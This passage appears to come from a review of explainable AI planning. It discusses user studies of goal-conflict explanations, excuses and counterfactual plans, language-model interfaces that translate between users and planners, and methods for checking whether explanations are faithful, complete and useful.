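Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, began with a test on six planning researchers from their own group. The task was to deliver packages with two trucks and little fuel. Each goal was worth between one and three points, and a plan could earn at most 14. The three people who could ask questions all reached 9 points, after an average of 6.3 attempts. Of the three who couldn't, one gave up after five attempts, and the other two used all ten and averaged 8.5 points. Because there were so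 few participants and they already knew the method, this was mainly a trial of the software. It did reveal a gap, since almost everyone began with an impossible selection of goals and couldn't ask why it was impossible.

The main study is *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues. Its method is meant for experts who face difficult trade-offs, such as mission controllers whose scientists want more observations than a rover can make. Such experts are scarce and hard to recruit. NASA employees would have been ideal participants for one task, but they couldn't take part for administrative reasons. The researchers therefore recruited people online and based one of the three tasks on a parent's afternoon of shopping, music lessons and football training, because many people know such afternoons well.

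Lay people have no preferences about a Mars rover, so the researchers again assigned points to every goal. Participants received £5, plus a bonus of £1.50, £2 or £2.50 for reaching 60%, 80% or 100% of the possible points. Eifler and Hoffmann had already conceded that points contradict the method's main assumption that users can't state their preferences as numbers. If users could, an ordinary optimiser would find the best plan and nobody would need to explore. The score is therefore useful only as a sign of how well people understood the conflicts.

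Each task had 40 participants, 20 who could ask questions and 20 who couldn't.

| Task | What the goals compete for | Number of goals | When the group with questions had the higher average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | fuel | 15 | after the first 12 minutes |
| A parent's afternoon | time | 13 | clearest advantage of the three |
| Mars rover | time and power | 14 | during the first 21 minutes |

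In the rover task, the group that couldn't ask questions caught up with the group that could, and both reached only about 80% of the points after half an hour. The advantage of asking questions was larger among people who had already done one of the other tasks. Participants rated the questions as helpful, averaging at least 5.5 out of 7 in every task. People who asked more questions tended to score higher, but the correlations were only about 0.3 and not statistically significant.

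The way the researchers excluded participants may have favoured the explanations. They dropped 11 people from the group that could ask questions because those people never asked any, but only two from the other group, for not completing the study properly. People who ignore a program's main feature may well be less careful in general, and the group without questions presumably still included such people.

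In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) report a larger version of the earlier study, with 100 people in each of three tasks, and conclude that the explanations let users find better trade-offs. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to chance, but the participants were again online workers. Later work on a conversational interface builds on this finding and does not include a group that received no explanations.

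Comments from the smaller study suggest that the explanations don't make clear what a conflict rules out. Three people didn't understand whether achieving one goal in a conflict rules out all the others or just one of them. Eifler and colleagues answer that it rules out all of them, but by their own definition, giving up any one goal resolves the conflict. In the hospital, the robot can deliver the meals and the laundry, or the meals and the samples. If even the researchers can get this wrong, the wording on the screen needs to be very clear.

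Of the people who had no explanations, seven said they would have liked to know which goals conflict. Thirteen wanted to know the rules of the task, such as whether one truck can leave a package for another to collect. One asked why so many goals were incompatible with taking grandma shopping. A list of conflicts doesn't answer that question, because it shows which goals conflict but not the causes, such as opening hours or the number of seats in the car. Knowing the cause could matter a great deal to a user trying to resolve the conflict, since a bigger car might make every goal achievable.

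### Excuses for having no plan

A household robot is in the living room, the kitchen door is locked, and its owner asks it to tidy the kitchen table. The only way to correct the request is to drop it, which doesn't help the owner. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, wanted the robot to reply that it could tidy the table if the door were unlocked. Their household robot often failed to find a plan because a sensor had malfunctioned, for instance when its vision system missed an object on a table. They define an excuse as a small change to the starting situation that would make the task solvable. An excuse may not change any fact that could contribute to the goal, because otherwise "I could tidy the table if it were tidy" would qualify.

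Usually many excuses are possible, so Göbelbecker and colleagues rank them. In their example, a robot has to get into room 1. Rooms 1 and 2 are both locked, and the key to each is inside the other.

An acceptable excuse makes no unnecessary changes. Putting both keys in the robot's room would solve the problem, but it isn't an acceptable excuse because the key to room 1 is enough. A good excuse is an acceptable one that can't be traced back to a better one. "If door 1 were unlocked" is acceptable but not good, because the robot could unlock door 1 itself if it had the key, or if door 2 were open and it could fetch the key. If each change to a fact has an assigned cost, a perfect excuse is a good excuse with the lowest cost.

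This ranking makes sense for a request for help, since it leaves the robot to do what it can itself, but it doesn't depend on what the user can do. Suppose again that the hospital robot can ask theatre to release the lift, but theatre agrees only if the operation hasn't started. This morning the operation has started. "If the lift were free" is then not a good excuse, because the robot could have got the lift released if the operation hadn't started. By this definition, the better excuse is "if the operation hadn't started", which nobody can change. The nurse, however, might still be able to persuade the theatre desk to release the lift for two minutes. Assigning a low cost to the lift being free wouldn't help, because costs only decide between excuses that are already good.

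### The nearest plan that would have worked

In *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, Belle (2025) treats the alternative as a course of action instead of a change to the starting facts. Researchers who study classifiers often explain a refused loan by describing the most similar application the program would have approved. For plans, Belle uses the most similar sequence of actions that would have produced the other outcome.

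The result then depends on what counts as similar. One of Belle's measures is the difference in length between the two plans. Another compares how many kinds of facts their actions involve, and a third combines these two measures. All three can give a distance of zero for plans that share no actions, provided the plans have the same length and involve the same number of kinds of facts. A user who asked for a small adjustment could therefore get a completely different plan. Belle notes that the right measure may depend on the application.

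The paper also covers cases where the robot lacks knowledge. In one example, the robot picks up a glass object and drops it. The robot doesn't know that the object broke because it doesn't know it was glass. To fix this, the robot can add an action that checks the material first, or somebody can tell it that the object is glass.

The user can often tell the robot a fact. If theatre has just released the lift and the robot's data is out of date, the nurse only needs a way to report the release. The user has less control over extra actions, because the robot has to carry them out and Belle's definitions don't cover actions by other people. A designer could add such actions to the task model, such as "nurse rings the theatre desk". The nearest plan that works might then include the phone call, and the explanation would contain the advice she needs. Belle's contribution is mathematical, so it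 doesn't establish whether people would find such plans useful.

### A reason and a remedy together

An excuse on its own can confuse the user. *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) describes a robot that leaves a small room by door A and takes a long way round, although its user expected it to use door B. She knows that the lights are off in the corridor beyond door B, but not that the door is locked or that the robot can't open locked doors or move in the dark. With model reconciliation, the robot would tell her that door B is locked and that it can't open locked doors, which explains the detour but not how to get the route she wanted. The excuse would be that the robot could have taken her route if door B were unlocked and the lights were on. Given only that excuse, she would wonder why the lights matter.

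Caglar's solution is an Actionable Reconciliation Explanation, which consists of a set of corrections $E$ to the user's model and a set of changes $\zeta$ to the situation or the robot. The corrections must make the robot's plan optimal in the user's model. The changes must make the user's plan optimal in both the robot's model and the user's corrected model, so that she can see why the changes would work. In the example, this last condition adds the fact that the robot can't move in the dark, which neither of the simpler answers contained. The program searches first for a small set of corrections, then for changes that fit it. If there are none, it tries other corrections.

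Such an explanation doesn't always exist, because the program can choose only from a list of permitted changes, and there may be none that would rescue the user's plan. This list is the natural place to record what users can do. For the nurse, it could include a call to the theatre desk and a later delivery time, but not a wider lift. Caglar includes every feasible change to the task and the robot, each with a cost. In the example with the two doors, one such change is adding sensors to the robot, which its manufacturer could do but most of its users couldn't.

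The user study had the same problem. Caglar showed 90 people, recruited online, two videos of a robot handling blocks. In one, the robot made two swaps where one seemed enough. It explained that it couldn't pick up heavy blocks, that block 4 was heavy, and that it could have made a single swap if block 4 had been lighter. A user can't make a block lighter. In the other video, the robot couldn't pick up a clear block from the table but could have picked it up from a purple divider, and a person could easily move the block there.

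One group read only the excuses, one only the explanations, and one the combination. Participants rated several statements on a seven-point scale, and Caglar converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Average rating | Excuse (29 people) | Explanation (31) | Both (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know how to get the robot to do the task my way | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| I found the robot's answer clear | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
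| I am satisfied with the robot's answer | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The combination scored significantly higher than either part alone on the first statement. Its clarity rating was significantly higher than the excuse's, but not the other part's. Satisfaction, trust and workload did not differ significantly.

The significance tests for these three statements treat each person's two ratings, one per video, as if they came from different people. The advantage over the explanation alone is large enough to remain significant in a stricter test that counts each person once, but the advantage over the excuse alone might not be. The second comparison is the more interesting one, because both groups learned what would have to change and only one learned why.

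The ratings also measure whether people felt they knew what to do, but nobody had to get the robot to do anything. Caglar doesn't report separate averages for the heavy block and the clear one, so participants may have felt equally well informed about a change they could make and one they couldn't.

### Showing what the robot expected to see

A robot that learns by trial and error may have no list of facts from which to pick a change. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* describes a way to generate a picture instead. Many such robots learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. The researchers trained a second network to predict in the opposite direction. It takes the action the user expected and the result of that action, and produces an image of the situation in which the robot would have chosen it. The user can then look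 for the difference between this image and the actual scene.

The 70 participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in a fictional world where the ingredients included lava and milk straight from a cow. The researchers had tampered with the scene in four ways, and participants had to identify what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions. A random guess would be right one time in 16. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw what the robot had expected at the moment of each snapshot.

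| What the researchers had done | Correct with the expected scene | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the robot didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked its way to an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

All the differences were statistically significant, and people with the extra images took no longer. Unlike the ratings in Caglar's study, these figures show that participants understood something better. In most of the scenarios, a user who can reach the object could also fix the problem by putting it back or clearing the way to it.

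The researchers hoped that users could control a robot by changing its surroundings, but they didn't test this. They also note that the robot would have to cope well with changes. To make theirs fail when they needed it to, they had trained it in only one unchanging scene, which is why removing an object that the recipe didn't require could confuse it. The expected scene would then lead the user to put the object back. This might get her the coffee, but she could easily conclude that the recipe needs the object, when the real remedy is to retrain the robot, which she can't do.

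## Using language models to translate between users and planners

A conflict finder can work out that the meals clash with the dressings, but only after somebody has specified which goals and which type of question to consider. Most people would rather just ask in ordinary language, and language models, which are programs trained to read and write ordinary text, can convert a typed question into the required form and the formal answer back into a sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues built a system that uses language models for these two translations, and a planner and a conflict finder for the calculation between them.

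### One question, from the ward and back

The hospital robot has enough charge for 24 minutes of work. Its plan covers the dressings, laundry and blood samples, but not the meals. A ward manager types, "How can we get lunch up here?"

| Component | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Question translator (language model) | picks a question type and matches "lunch" to a known goal | type: how; goal: meals |
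| Question translator (language model) | restates the question so that she can check it | "How can the meals be delivered?" |
| Conflict finder (no language model) | finds the corrections that keep the meals | {dressings, laundry}, {dressings, samples} |
| Explanation translator (language model) | puts the sets into a sentence | "You'd have to give up the dressings, and either the laundry or the samples." |

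Only the conflict finder determines what is possible. The wording of the question still matters, because "Can we get lunch up here?" belongs to a type whose formal answer is just "no". Fouilhé and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the explanation translator both the conflicts and the corrections for every question. The translator can then suggest what to change, or answer a follow-up question without a new calculation.

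The explanation translator doesn't receive the plan or the value of each goal. It is instructed to rely only on the conflicts and corrections, and warned that nothing can be rescheduled. Without that warning, a language model might well suggest a helpful-sounding change that no planner has checked, such as having lunch at three o'clock.

If a user mentions a goal that isn't on the list, another language model called the goal translator writes it in temporal logic, a notation for conditions on the whole course of a plan. For example, "never bring kids shopping" becomes $\Box \neg at(kid, store)$, which means that the child is never at the store. This is slightly stricter than the request because it also rules out visits to the store for other reasons.

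### Whether the language model could do the planning too

Fouilhé and colleagues use a conventional program for planning, partly because earlier studies found language models unreliable at it. Newer models are much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with conventional planners on 360 new tasks of eight standard kinds, using a validation program to check every plan. In the current version of the results, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best of three conventional planners solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, but GPT-4.1 solved only 20. Fouilhé and colleagues' conversational system uses GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1.

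Conventional planners run on a single processor core and are still well ahead at finding the best plan rather than just a valid one. For questions about conflicts, their more important advantage is that they can provide proof. A conflict means that no plan exists, and a conventional planner can prove this by searching every possibility, though it may run out of time first. A language model's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that there isn't one. Benchmark tasks normally have solutions, so if failure counted as proof, most or all of Gemini's 115 unsolved tasks would have looked like conflicts.

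Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell to 231 and GPT-5's to 152, so meaningful names evidently give language models some help. A model that has to explain "zone_7_state = 2" to a nurse lacks that help. Unless someone has told it what the code means, it may guess, as the nurse did, that zone 7 has a fault.

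### What 131 people did with the system

To test the conversational interface, Fouilhé and colleagues recruited 131 people online and had them plan a family's day. The task had 19 goals, with 224 conflicts and 313 corrections among them. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable achievable combination. One group could type questions or click suggested ones, and language models translated between these participants and the planner. The other group chose from the fixed question types and read answers made from templates. Both groups used the same planner and conflict finder.

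| | Conversation (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average time, in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not significant, but people in the conversation group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. They asked half as many questions, but a single question could trigger several queries to the conflict finder, and their questions led to an average of 41.7 queries. One popular suggested question was whether any other goals could be added while keeping the current ones, and clicking it checked every missing goal. People with templates had to check the goals one at a time. This could explain much of the difference in ratings, and a designer could add such a button to the template interface without a language model.

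Typing freely seems to have mattered less than one might expect. In a pilot study, people often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added a language model that suggests up to three at a time. In the main study, 61.7% of the conversation group's 1,679 questions came from these suggestions. (The total presumably includes the practice task, since 66 people asking 11.4 questions each would produce less than half as many.) Half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer.

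In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of about 0.33), but there was no such pattern in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues think this suggests that the interface helps those who use it most. However, people who plan carefully may both ask more questions and score higher.

The researchers then checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the system had correctly identified both the type and the goal in 91. With a sample this size, the true rate could be from about 84% to 95%. It may be lower for questions people write themselves, because suggested questions are presumably easier for the system to interpret. In most of the failures, the system either asked for an unnecessary clarification or treated a new question as a follow-up, so the explanation translator answered without the necessary calculation.

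The study did not measure the accuracy of the other translations. The researchers switched off the goal translator so that everyone would have the same task, and left the correctness of the summarised answers to later work. With 224 conflicts, nearly every useful answer has to be a summary. A participant who followed a wrong summary would often have found out quickly, because the planner would have rejected the next selection of goals, but a ward manager who had already cancelled the dressings would find out too late.

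### Changing the presentation for different readers

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) adapts the prompt, the instructions given to a language model, to the person who will read the explanation. Its system, COMPASS, chooses the level of detail (high or summary), the tone (formal or casual) and the format (numbered list, paragraph or bullet points). It bases these choices on the reader's profile (AI expert, expert in finance or administration, or non-expert), on how often people with that profile have accepted or rejected each option, and on a prediction of the reader's attention and understanding.

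For each option, the program estimates the probability of acceptance as

$$r = \frac{\text{accepted} + 1}{\text{accepted} + \text{rejected} + 2}$$

and gives the option a value of $5 + 15\,\kappa\, r^{0.88}$. Here $\kappa$ is 1 if the option suits the reader's state of mind, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. Since nobody can observe that state directly, the program averages over the possibilities according to how likely they are.

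In a demonstration, AI experts had accepted explanations in paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times, so $r$ was 30/39, or 0.77. After more feedback, the totals were 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, and $r$ fell to 35/93, or 0.38. With $\kappa = 1$, the value of a paragraph dropped from 16.9 to 11.3, and the program switched to a numbered list. Later, it received a prediction that the expert was tired after a long day and switched to a short explanation in bullet points. The researchers supplied this prediction themselves, because COMPASS needs a separate program to estimate attention and doesn't include one.

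Acceptance doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the adaptation changes only the presentation. Every prompt contains instructions to summarize the plan, explain the Pareto front (the plans whose cost can't be reduced without lowering the chance of success) and give details of the best solution. A non-expert therefore gets a casual explanation of the Pareto front even if it doesn't answer her question.

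#### How well the explanations fitted

Vázquez and colleagues showed 32 people explanations of two plans, one for robots and a worker on a building site, the other for a farm. Participants rated the detail, tone and format of each explanation, then chose the settings they preferred and rated a new explanation that used them. The table shows how many of these ratings rose, stayed the same or fell.

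| | Building site: rose / same / fell | Farm: rose / same / fell |
|---|---|---|
| 15 AI experts | 21 / 14 / 10 | 24 / 10 / 11 |
| 13 non-experts | 16 / 10 / 13 | 17 / 15 / 7 |
| 4 experts in finance and management | 3 / 2 / 7 | 4 / 3 / 5 |

These results provide little evidence about the automatic adaptation, because participants chose the new settings themselves. The two sets of ratings also aren't quite comparable. For example, participants first rated how appropriate the tone was, and later whether it was better. Someone who found both explanations equally good could therefore have given a lower number the second time. All four finance and management experts initially gave the tone of the building-site explanation the top rating, so their ratings could not rise.

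The prompts also didn't always work as intended. Of the 19 people who received a detailed explanation of the building-site plan, 12 thought it was a summary. Five other people, all with a background in computer science, tried to guess the intended audience of each explanation. For the farm, they recognised 90% of the explanations meant for AI experts but only 23% of those meant for non-experts. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that technical terms from the planner's output may have made explanations seem written for AI experts. If so, asking a language model for a simple tone was not enough to make it replace those terms with words the reader would know.

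### Dropped conditions and added reasons

A translation can mislead the user by leaving out part of the planner's answer or by adding to it. Suppose the explanation translator had told the ward manager only "You'd have to give up the dressings." This is true, and shorter and easier to read than the full answer, but it is incomplete, so she would give up the dressings and still not get the meals. If the translator had instead said "You'd have to give up the dressings and either the laundry or the samples, because the meal trolley is slow in the lift," the advice would be right, but she might ask for a faster trolley because of the invented reason.

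Similar errors can occur when a language model writes the task model. In another test of COMPASS, three language models converted 20 descriptions of building projects into input for a planner. The planner found plans for all 20 of DeepSeek-V3.2's versions, but for only 4 each of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Vázquez and colleagues attribute the failures to incomplete descriptions, such as one in which nobody was able to do the finishing work. If the three models worked from the same descriptions, however, the planner should have found no plan for DeepSeek's version of that project either. DeepSeek may have given somebody the missing skill, which would make its translation unfaithful even though it led to a plan. According to *TESS* (2026), most methods in which language models write planning specifications are still largely limited to small, classical problems and struggle when there are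 many objects.

A common safeguard is to translate the formal version back into words. The conversational system does this when it restates the question, and the user can object if the restatement is wrong. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) automates this check for temporal logic. It translates each formula back into English, scores the result against the original request, and withholds the formula if the score is too low. In one example, the back-translation scored 95 out of 100 for its logic but 40 for its time limits, and the program withheld the formula.

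The user's words can also come back unchanged when the formula is wrong. *VeriTrans* (2026) points out that comparing the two texts tests only whether the system is self-consistent. If both translations take "the lift is held" to mean somebody has turned the key, the nurse will read her own sentence back and approve it, although she meant that theatre had rung down. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) similarly warns that a successful round trip doesn't always mean the formula is correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a stronger test that checks whether two formulas are logically equivalent, but this requires a correct formula for comparison, and nobody has one for a question a user has just typed.

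### Rebuilding the formal answer from the text

An explanation is easier to check than a question, because the correct formal version already exists. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, use this for certificates, the records with which a verification program shows that a system does or doesn't have some property. One neural network turns a certificate $C$ into English. Another network sees only the English and rebuilds a certificate $C'$ from it. A conventional program then compares the facts in the two, $F(C)$ and $F(C')$:

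$$\text{soundness} = \frac{|F(C) \cap F(C')|}{|F(C')|}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{|F(C) \cap F(C')|}{|F(C)|}$$

Soundness is the share of rebuilt facts that were in the original, and completeness is the share of original facts that were rebuilt. An explanation passes if its soundness is 1.

The same measures apply to the ward manager's answer. The conflict finder returned two options with two goals each, which makes four facts of the form "option 1 includes the dressings".

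| What she reads | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the dressings, and either the laundry or the samples. | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Give up the laundry, and either the dressings or the samples. | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Give up the dressings. | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| The correct answer, plus the slow trolley | 4/4 | 4/4 |

The check catches the answer that confuses the laundry with the dressings. The answer with the dropped condition passes as sound, and only its low completeness reveals the error. The rebuilding step leaves out the slow trolley, because a list of options has no place for a reason, so the check misses it. For advice like this, it would be safer to compare whole options or to have the planner test exactly what the sentence recommends.

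Rodriguez and colleagues tested the method on 420 certificates about financial compliance. Their trained networks produced sound explanations for 90.0%, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of general language models, which used Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles. The comparison is uneven because the trained networks reached 90.0% by choosing among the results of 37 settings, often using the completeness score from the same check that graded them, while each pair of language models had one attempt. With a single setting, the trained networks scored only 61.7%. The language models also lost marks for harmless slips, such as writing "CounterPartyExposure" with a capital P.

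Of the 42 explanations that failed, 20 assigned a fact to the wrong part of the argument, 14 left something out, which led to a false fact in the rebuilt certificate, and 8 misdescribed the structure, for instance by calling a repeating cycle the path that leads to it. The rebuilding network also wrongly rejected 3.6% of the reference explanations, and it could wrongly accept a vague text by guessing the right certificate. The rebuilding network was evidently reading the sentences rather than a private code that the two networks might have developed while training together, because soundness fell from 61.7% to 6.2% when the researchers shuffled the words.

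Rodriguez and colleagues suggest extending the check to plans by accepting a description only if a program can recover the same actions and causal links from it, but they haven't tested this. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that contrastive explanations and model reconciliation don't transfer to planners that choose paths through continuous terrain with uncertain results, because those methods depend on discrete, labelled actions and states. A round-trip check would have the same difficulty because it needs an answer made up of separate facts.

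### When the language model makes the plan

Now that language models can solve many planning tasks, a hospital might let one model both plan and explain. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model's explanations of its own answers are unlikely to come from real introspection, and that faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the explanation. In the conversational system, explanations can be checked against the conflict finder's output, which shows the right answer. If the ward manager asks a language model why it chose the corridor, there is no such record to check its answer against.

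*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary study of how people respond to such planners. Thirty participants judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Each saw two plans from a conventional planner and two from each of three versions of GPT-4o: one on its own, one with explanations, and one that revised part of its plan on request. The conventional planner was always right, but the researchers made half of the plans from each GPT-4o version wrong to resemble its performance at the time. The results may therefore not carry over to current models.

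Correctness had by far the largest effect on trust. At the end, participants rated their trust in the conventional planner at 6.27 on a seven-point scale and in plain GPT-4o at 3.85. Explanations made no significant difference to trust, which is reasonable for a planner that was wrong half the time. Trust averaged 4.45 after a revision, although participants judged revised plans slightly less accurately than plain ones. Neither difference was significant, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the chance to revise a plan may make people trust it too much.

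With explanations, participants judged an average of 1.76 out of 2 plans correctly, significantly more than the 1.52 for plain GPT-4o. However, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was correct. Participants read these explanations before judging, but they judged the plain GPT-4o plans before learning whether those plans were correct. The gain therefore shows mainly that people judge plans better when they are told the answer, and even then they misjudged about one plan in eight.

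GPT-4o could not have written these explanations reliably, because if it could detect which of its plans were wrong, it could have corrected them. A validation program with a task model could supply most of the content, because it can identify the action that fails, the missing precondition and the goal that the plan doesn't reach. A language model would then only have to put these facts into words.

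## Measuring explanations, and why accurate ones may not help

A validation program can confirm that "the lift is held for theatre" agrees with the robot's task model, but not that the nurse understood the sentence or that it will help her get her dressings sooner. Researchers use different measures for accuracy, understanding and practical benefit, and an explanation that does well on one may do badly on another.

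| Measure | How researchers score it | What a high score doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | compare each stated reason with the planner's model | that the model is right, or that anybody understands the reason |
| Fit with the user's vocabulary | count the terms she knows, or ask readers whom the text seems meant for | that she and the planner mean the same thing by a term |
| Comprehension | ask questions about the explanation | that she can use what she has understood |
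| Prediction | ask what the system will do in a new case | that she knows why; she may simply expect it to do the same again |
| Task performance | record time, errors or points | that she understood the system |
| Satisfaction | ask for a rating | that the explanation is true or useful |
| Trust | ask for a rating, or count how often she accepts a plan | that the system deserves it |

Ratings are easy to collect, and researchers sometimes use them in place of a measure that is harder to obtain. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) describes a study of how an explanation's length affects comprehension of a schedule. Participants compared an explanation that cited two preferences with one that cited three or four, and said which was easier to understand and which they would be more likely to give others. They favoured the shorter one, but neither question tested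 whether they had understood it.

### Checking a reason against the scheduler

Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, sets a strict standard of fidelity for programs that schedule Earth observation satellites. When somebody orders an image, the scheduler has to find a satellite that can photograph the place, store the image and later send it to a ground station. If no schedule can include the order, the operator gets a certificate, which here means a small set of constraints from the scheduler's own model that together rule the order out. Khan sets three requirements:

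- Soundness means that every cited constraint belongs to the model and does what the explanation claims. For a rejected order, the cited constraints must rule it out together, and each must be necessary for that.
- Minimality means that no smaller selection of the cited constraints would rule the order out.
- Completeness means that nothing is missing, so the cited constraints are enough to prove that the order is impossible.

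For rejected orders, soundness in this sense includes the other two. It is stricter than the soundness score of Rodriguez and colleagues, which only measures how many of the facts recovered from a text were in the original.

A simplified version of Khan's test case shows how the program finds a certificate. An order needs 1.8 GB of storage. Satellite A has room for it, but its orbit never passes within reach of the only ground station, on Svalbard. Satellite B can reach the station but has only 1.6 GB free. Both need 150 seconds to turn from one target to another. The program adds the requirement that the schedule include the order, which makes the problem unsolvable, and then leaves out one constraint at a time.

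| Constraint left out | Can the order be scheduled? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 150 seconds to turn | no | discards the constraint |
| an image on A needs a later contact with a ground station | yes, on A | puts it back |
| the storage limit on B | yes, on B | puts it back |

The two remaining constraints form the certificate. The operator reads that satellite A has no later contact with a ground station and that satellite B has too little storage.

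Khan's full test had three satellites and ten orders, seven of them impossible. The seven certificates cited 15 constraints, and all 15 passed the checks. Khan compared the certificates with the output of a post hoc program, which inspects the finished schedule without access to the scheduler's constraints. It reports what blocks the most promising opportunity to take the image. Lack of storage was enough to block two of the orders, but the program also listed a missing ground contact as a cause, so an operator might have paid for a contact she didn't need. Three other orders had two causes, as in the example, and the program reported only the missing contact for each.

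The perfect score reveals little about the method, because the algorithm guarantees sound certificates, as Khan acknowledges. It mainly shows that the software works. Khan also used the certificates as the correct answers in the comparison, so the rival program could at best have tied. He built that program himself to represent earlier approaches, and he designed the single test case to include orders with two causes.

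### Whether a certificate tells the operator what to do

Khan warns that reporting only one of two joint causes leads to corrections that have no effect. But in his own test, removing either cause makes the order possible. An operator who knew only about the missing contact could arrange one for satellite A and get her image. She wouldn't know that she could instead free 0.2 GB on satellite B, which might cost much less.

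A certificate that passes all three tests can mislead the operator more seriously. Suppose satellite A also has only 1.6 GB free. The certificate is still valid by the formal definition, because its two constraints together rule out the order and neither does so alone. But if the operator arranges a later contact for A, the scheduler will reject the order again, since the image doesn't fit. The certificate omitted a second conflict, between the storage limits on A and B. Freeing space on B would resolve both conflicts. As with the hospital robot's four jobs, the operator needs a correction set, because knowing one conflict is not enough to act on.

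A certificate doesn't tell the operator what to change, so Khan adds a separate search for the smallest correction. The search considers only what an operator can influence, such as the permitted cloud cover, the storage reserve or the number of ground contacts. The operator might read that the order becomes possible if she accepts 28% cloud instead of 20%, or adds a contact between 14:00 and 14:12. The program then solves the whole schedule again to check the correction, which would expose the hidden conflict on satellite A. In the test, corrections based on the certificates made all seven orders possible, but Khan didn't test the search for the smallest correction, and no operators took part.

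Users of another system asked for something similar. *U-Define* (2026) describes a language-model planner for which people write their own hard rules and softer preferences. They often found its ratings of how well a plan met their preferences confusing or at odds with their own judgement. The paper recommends showing exactly which rules a plan satisfies or breaks, suggesting how to revise the rules, and previewing how those revisions would change the plan.

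### Understanding a correction without being able to use it

Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2022), in *VizXP*, measured both how well people understood explanations and what they could do with that understanding. They analysed results from 170 people recruited online, who planned the delivery of a package by truck and aeroplane. Each participant started with a description that contained a mistake. Some read that aeroplanes could fly between any two places, when they could fly only between hubs, and others read the wrong starting place for the package. Participants received a correction after making a plan that worked under the false description.

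One group read the correction as text, and the other also got a diagram showing the places, the steps of their plan and the objects involved in any error. Everyone then answered seven questions about the correction and tried to repair the plan.

| | Text and diagram (87 people) | Text only (83 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| People who repaired their plan | 70.1% | 62.7% |

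The difference in answers was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the difference in repaired plans was not (p = 0.30). Kumar and colleagues expect that the difference in repaired plans would be significant in a larger study, which assumes that the difference is real.

Participants therefore found the same correction easier to understand as a diagram than as text. But the diagram also showed where the participant's own plan failed, which the text did not. Text that named the faulty step might have reduced the difference.

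Kumar and colleagues stress that the diagram helped people with a background in computer science most. In this group, 80% repaired their plan with the diagram and 58.5% with text alone. Subtracting them from the totals shows that the diagram gave everyone else almost no advantage. About 65% of the others repaired their plan with it and 67% without it, and they averaged 5.4 correct answers with it and 5.2 without it. A nurse is probably more like the people without a computer science background. However, results from such small subgroups are unreliable, and it is odd that computer scientists understood the text less well than other people did.

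Eleven participants answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but still failed to repair their plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typos and conclude that the questions are the better measure of understanding. Typos may well explain some of the failures, but making a plan also requires working out the consequences of a rule over several steps, and participants couldn't test the repaired plan as they had the first. Similarly, a nurse can understand that robots keep out of a held lift and still not work out that she should order the dressings before the next operation.

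Task performance is an imperfect measure of understanding, since people can do well by following a hint without knowing the reason for it. But it can show when an accurate explanation doesn't help. In the Lunar Lander study, for example, players improved only when a program selected the true reasons that mattered at that moment.

### More confidence, hardly better predictions

A prediction test asks the user what the system will do in a case she hasn't seen. A nurse who has learned the rule about held lifts should be able to predict which way the robot will go tomorrow if the lift is free. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 people a prediction test on a language model instead of a planner. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and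 then with it.

With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Guessing would give about 50%. Hong and Roth describe some of the explanations as "persuasive but not diagnostic". One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Plausible details like this led some people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

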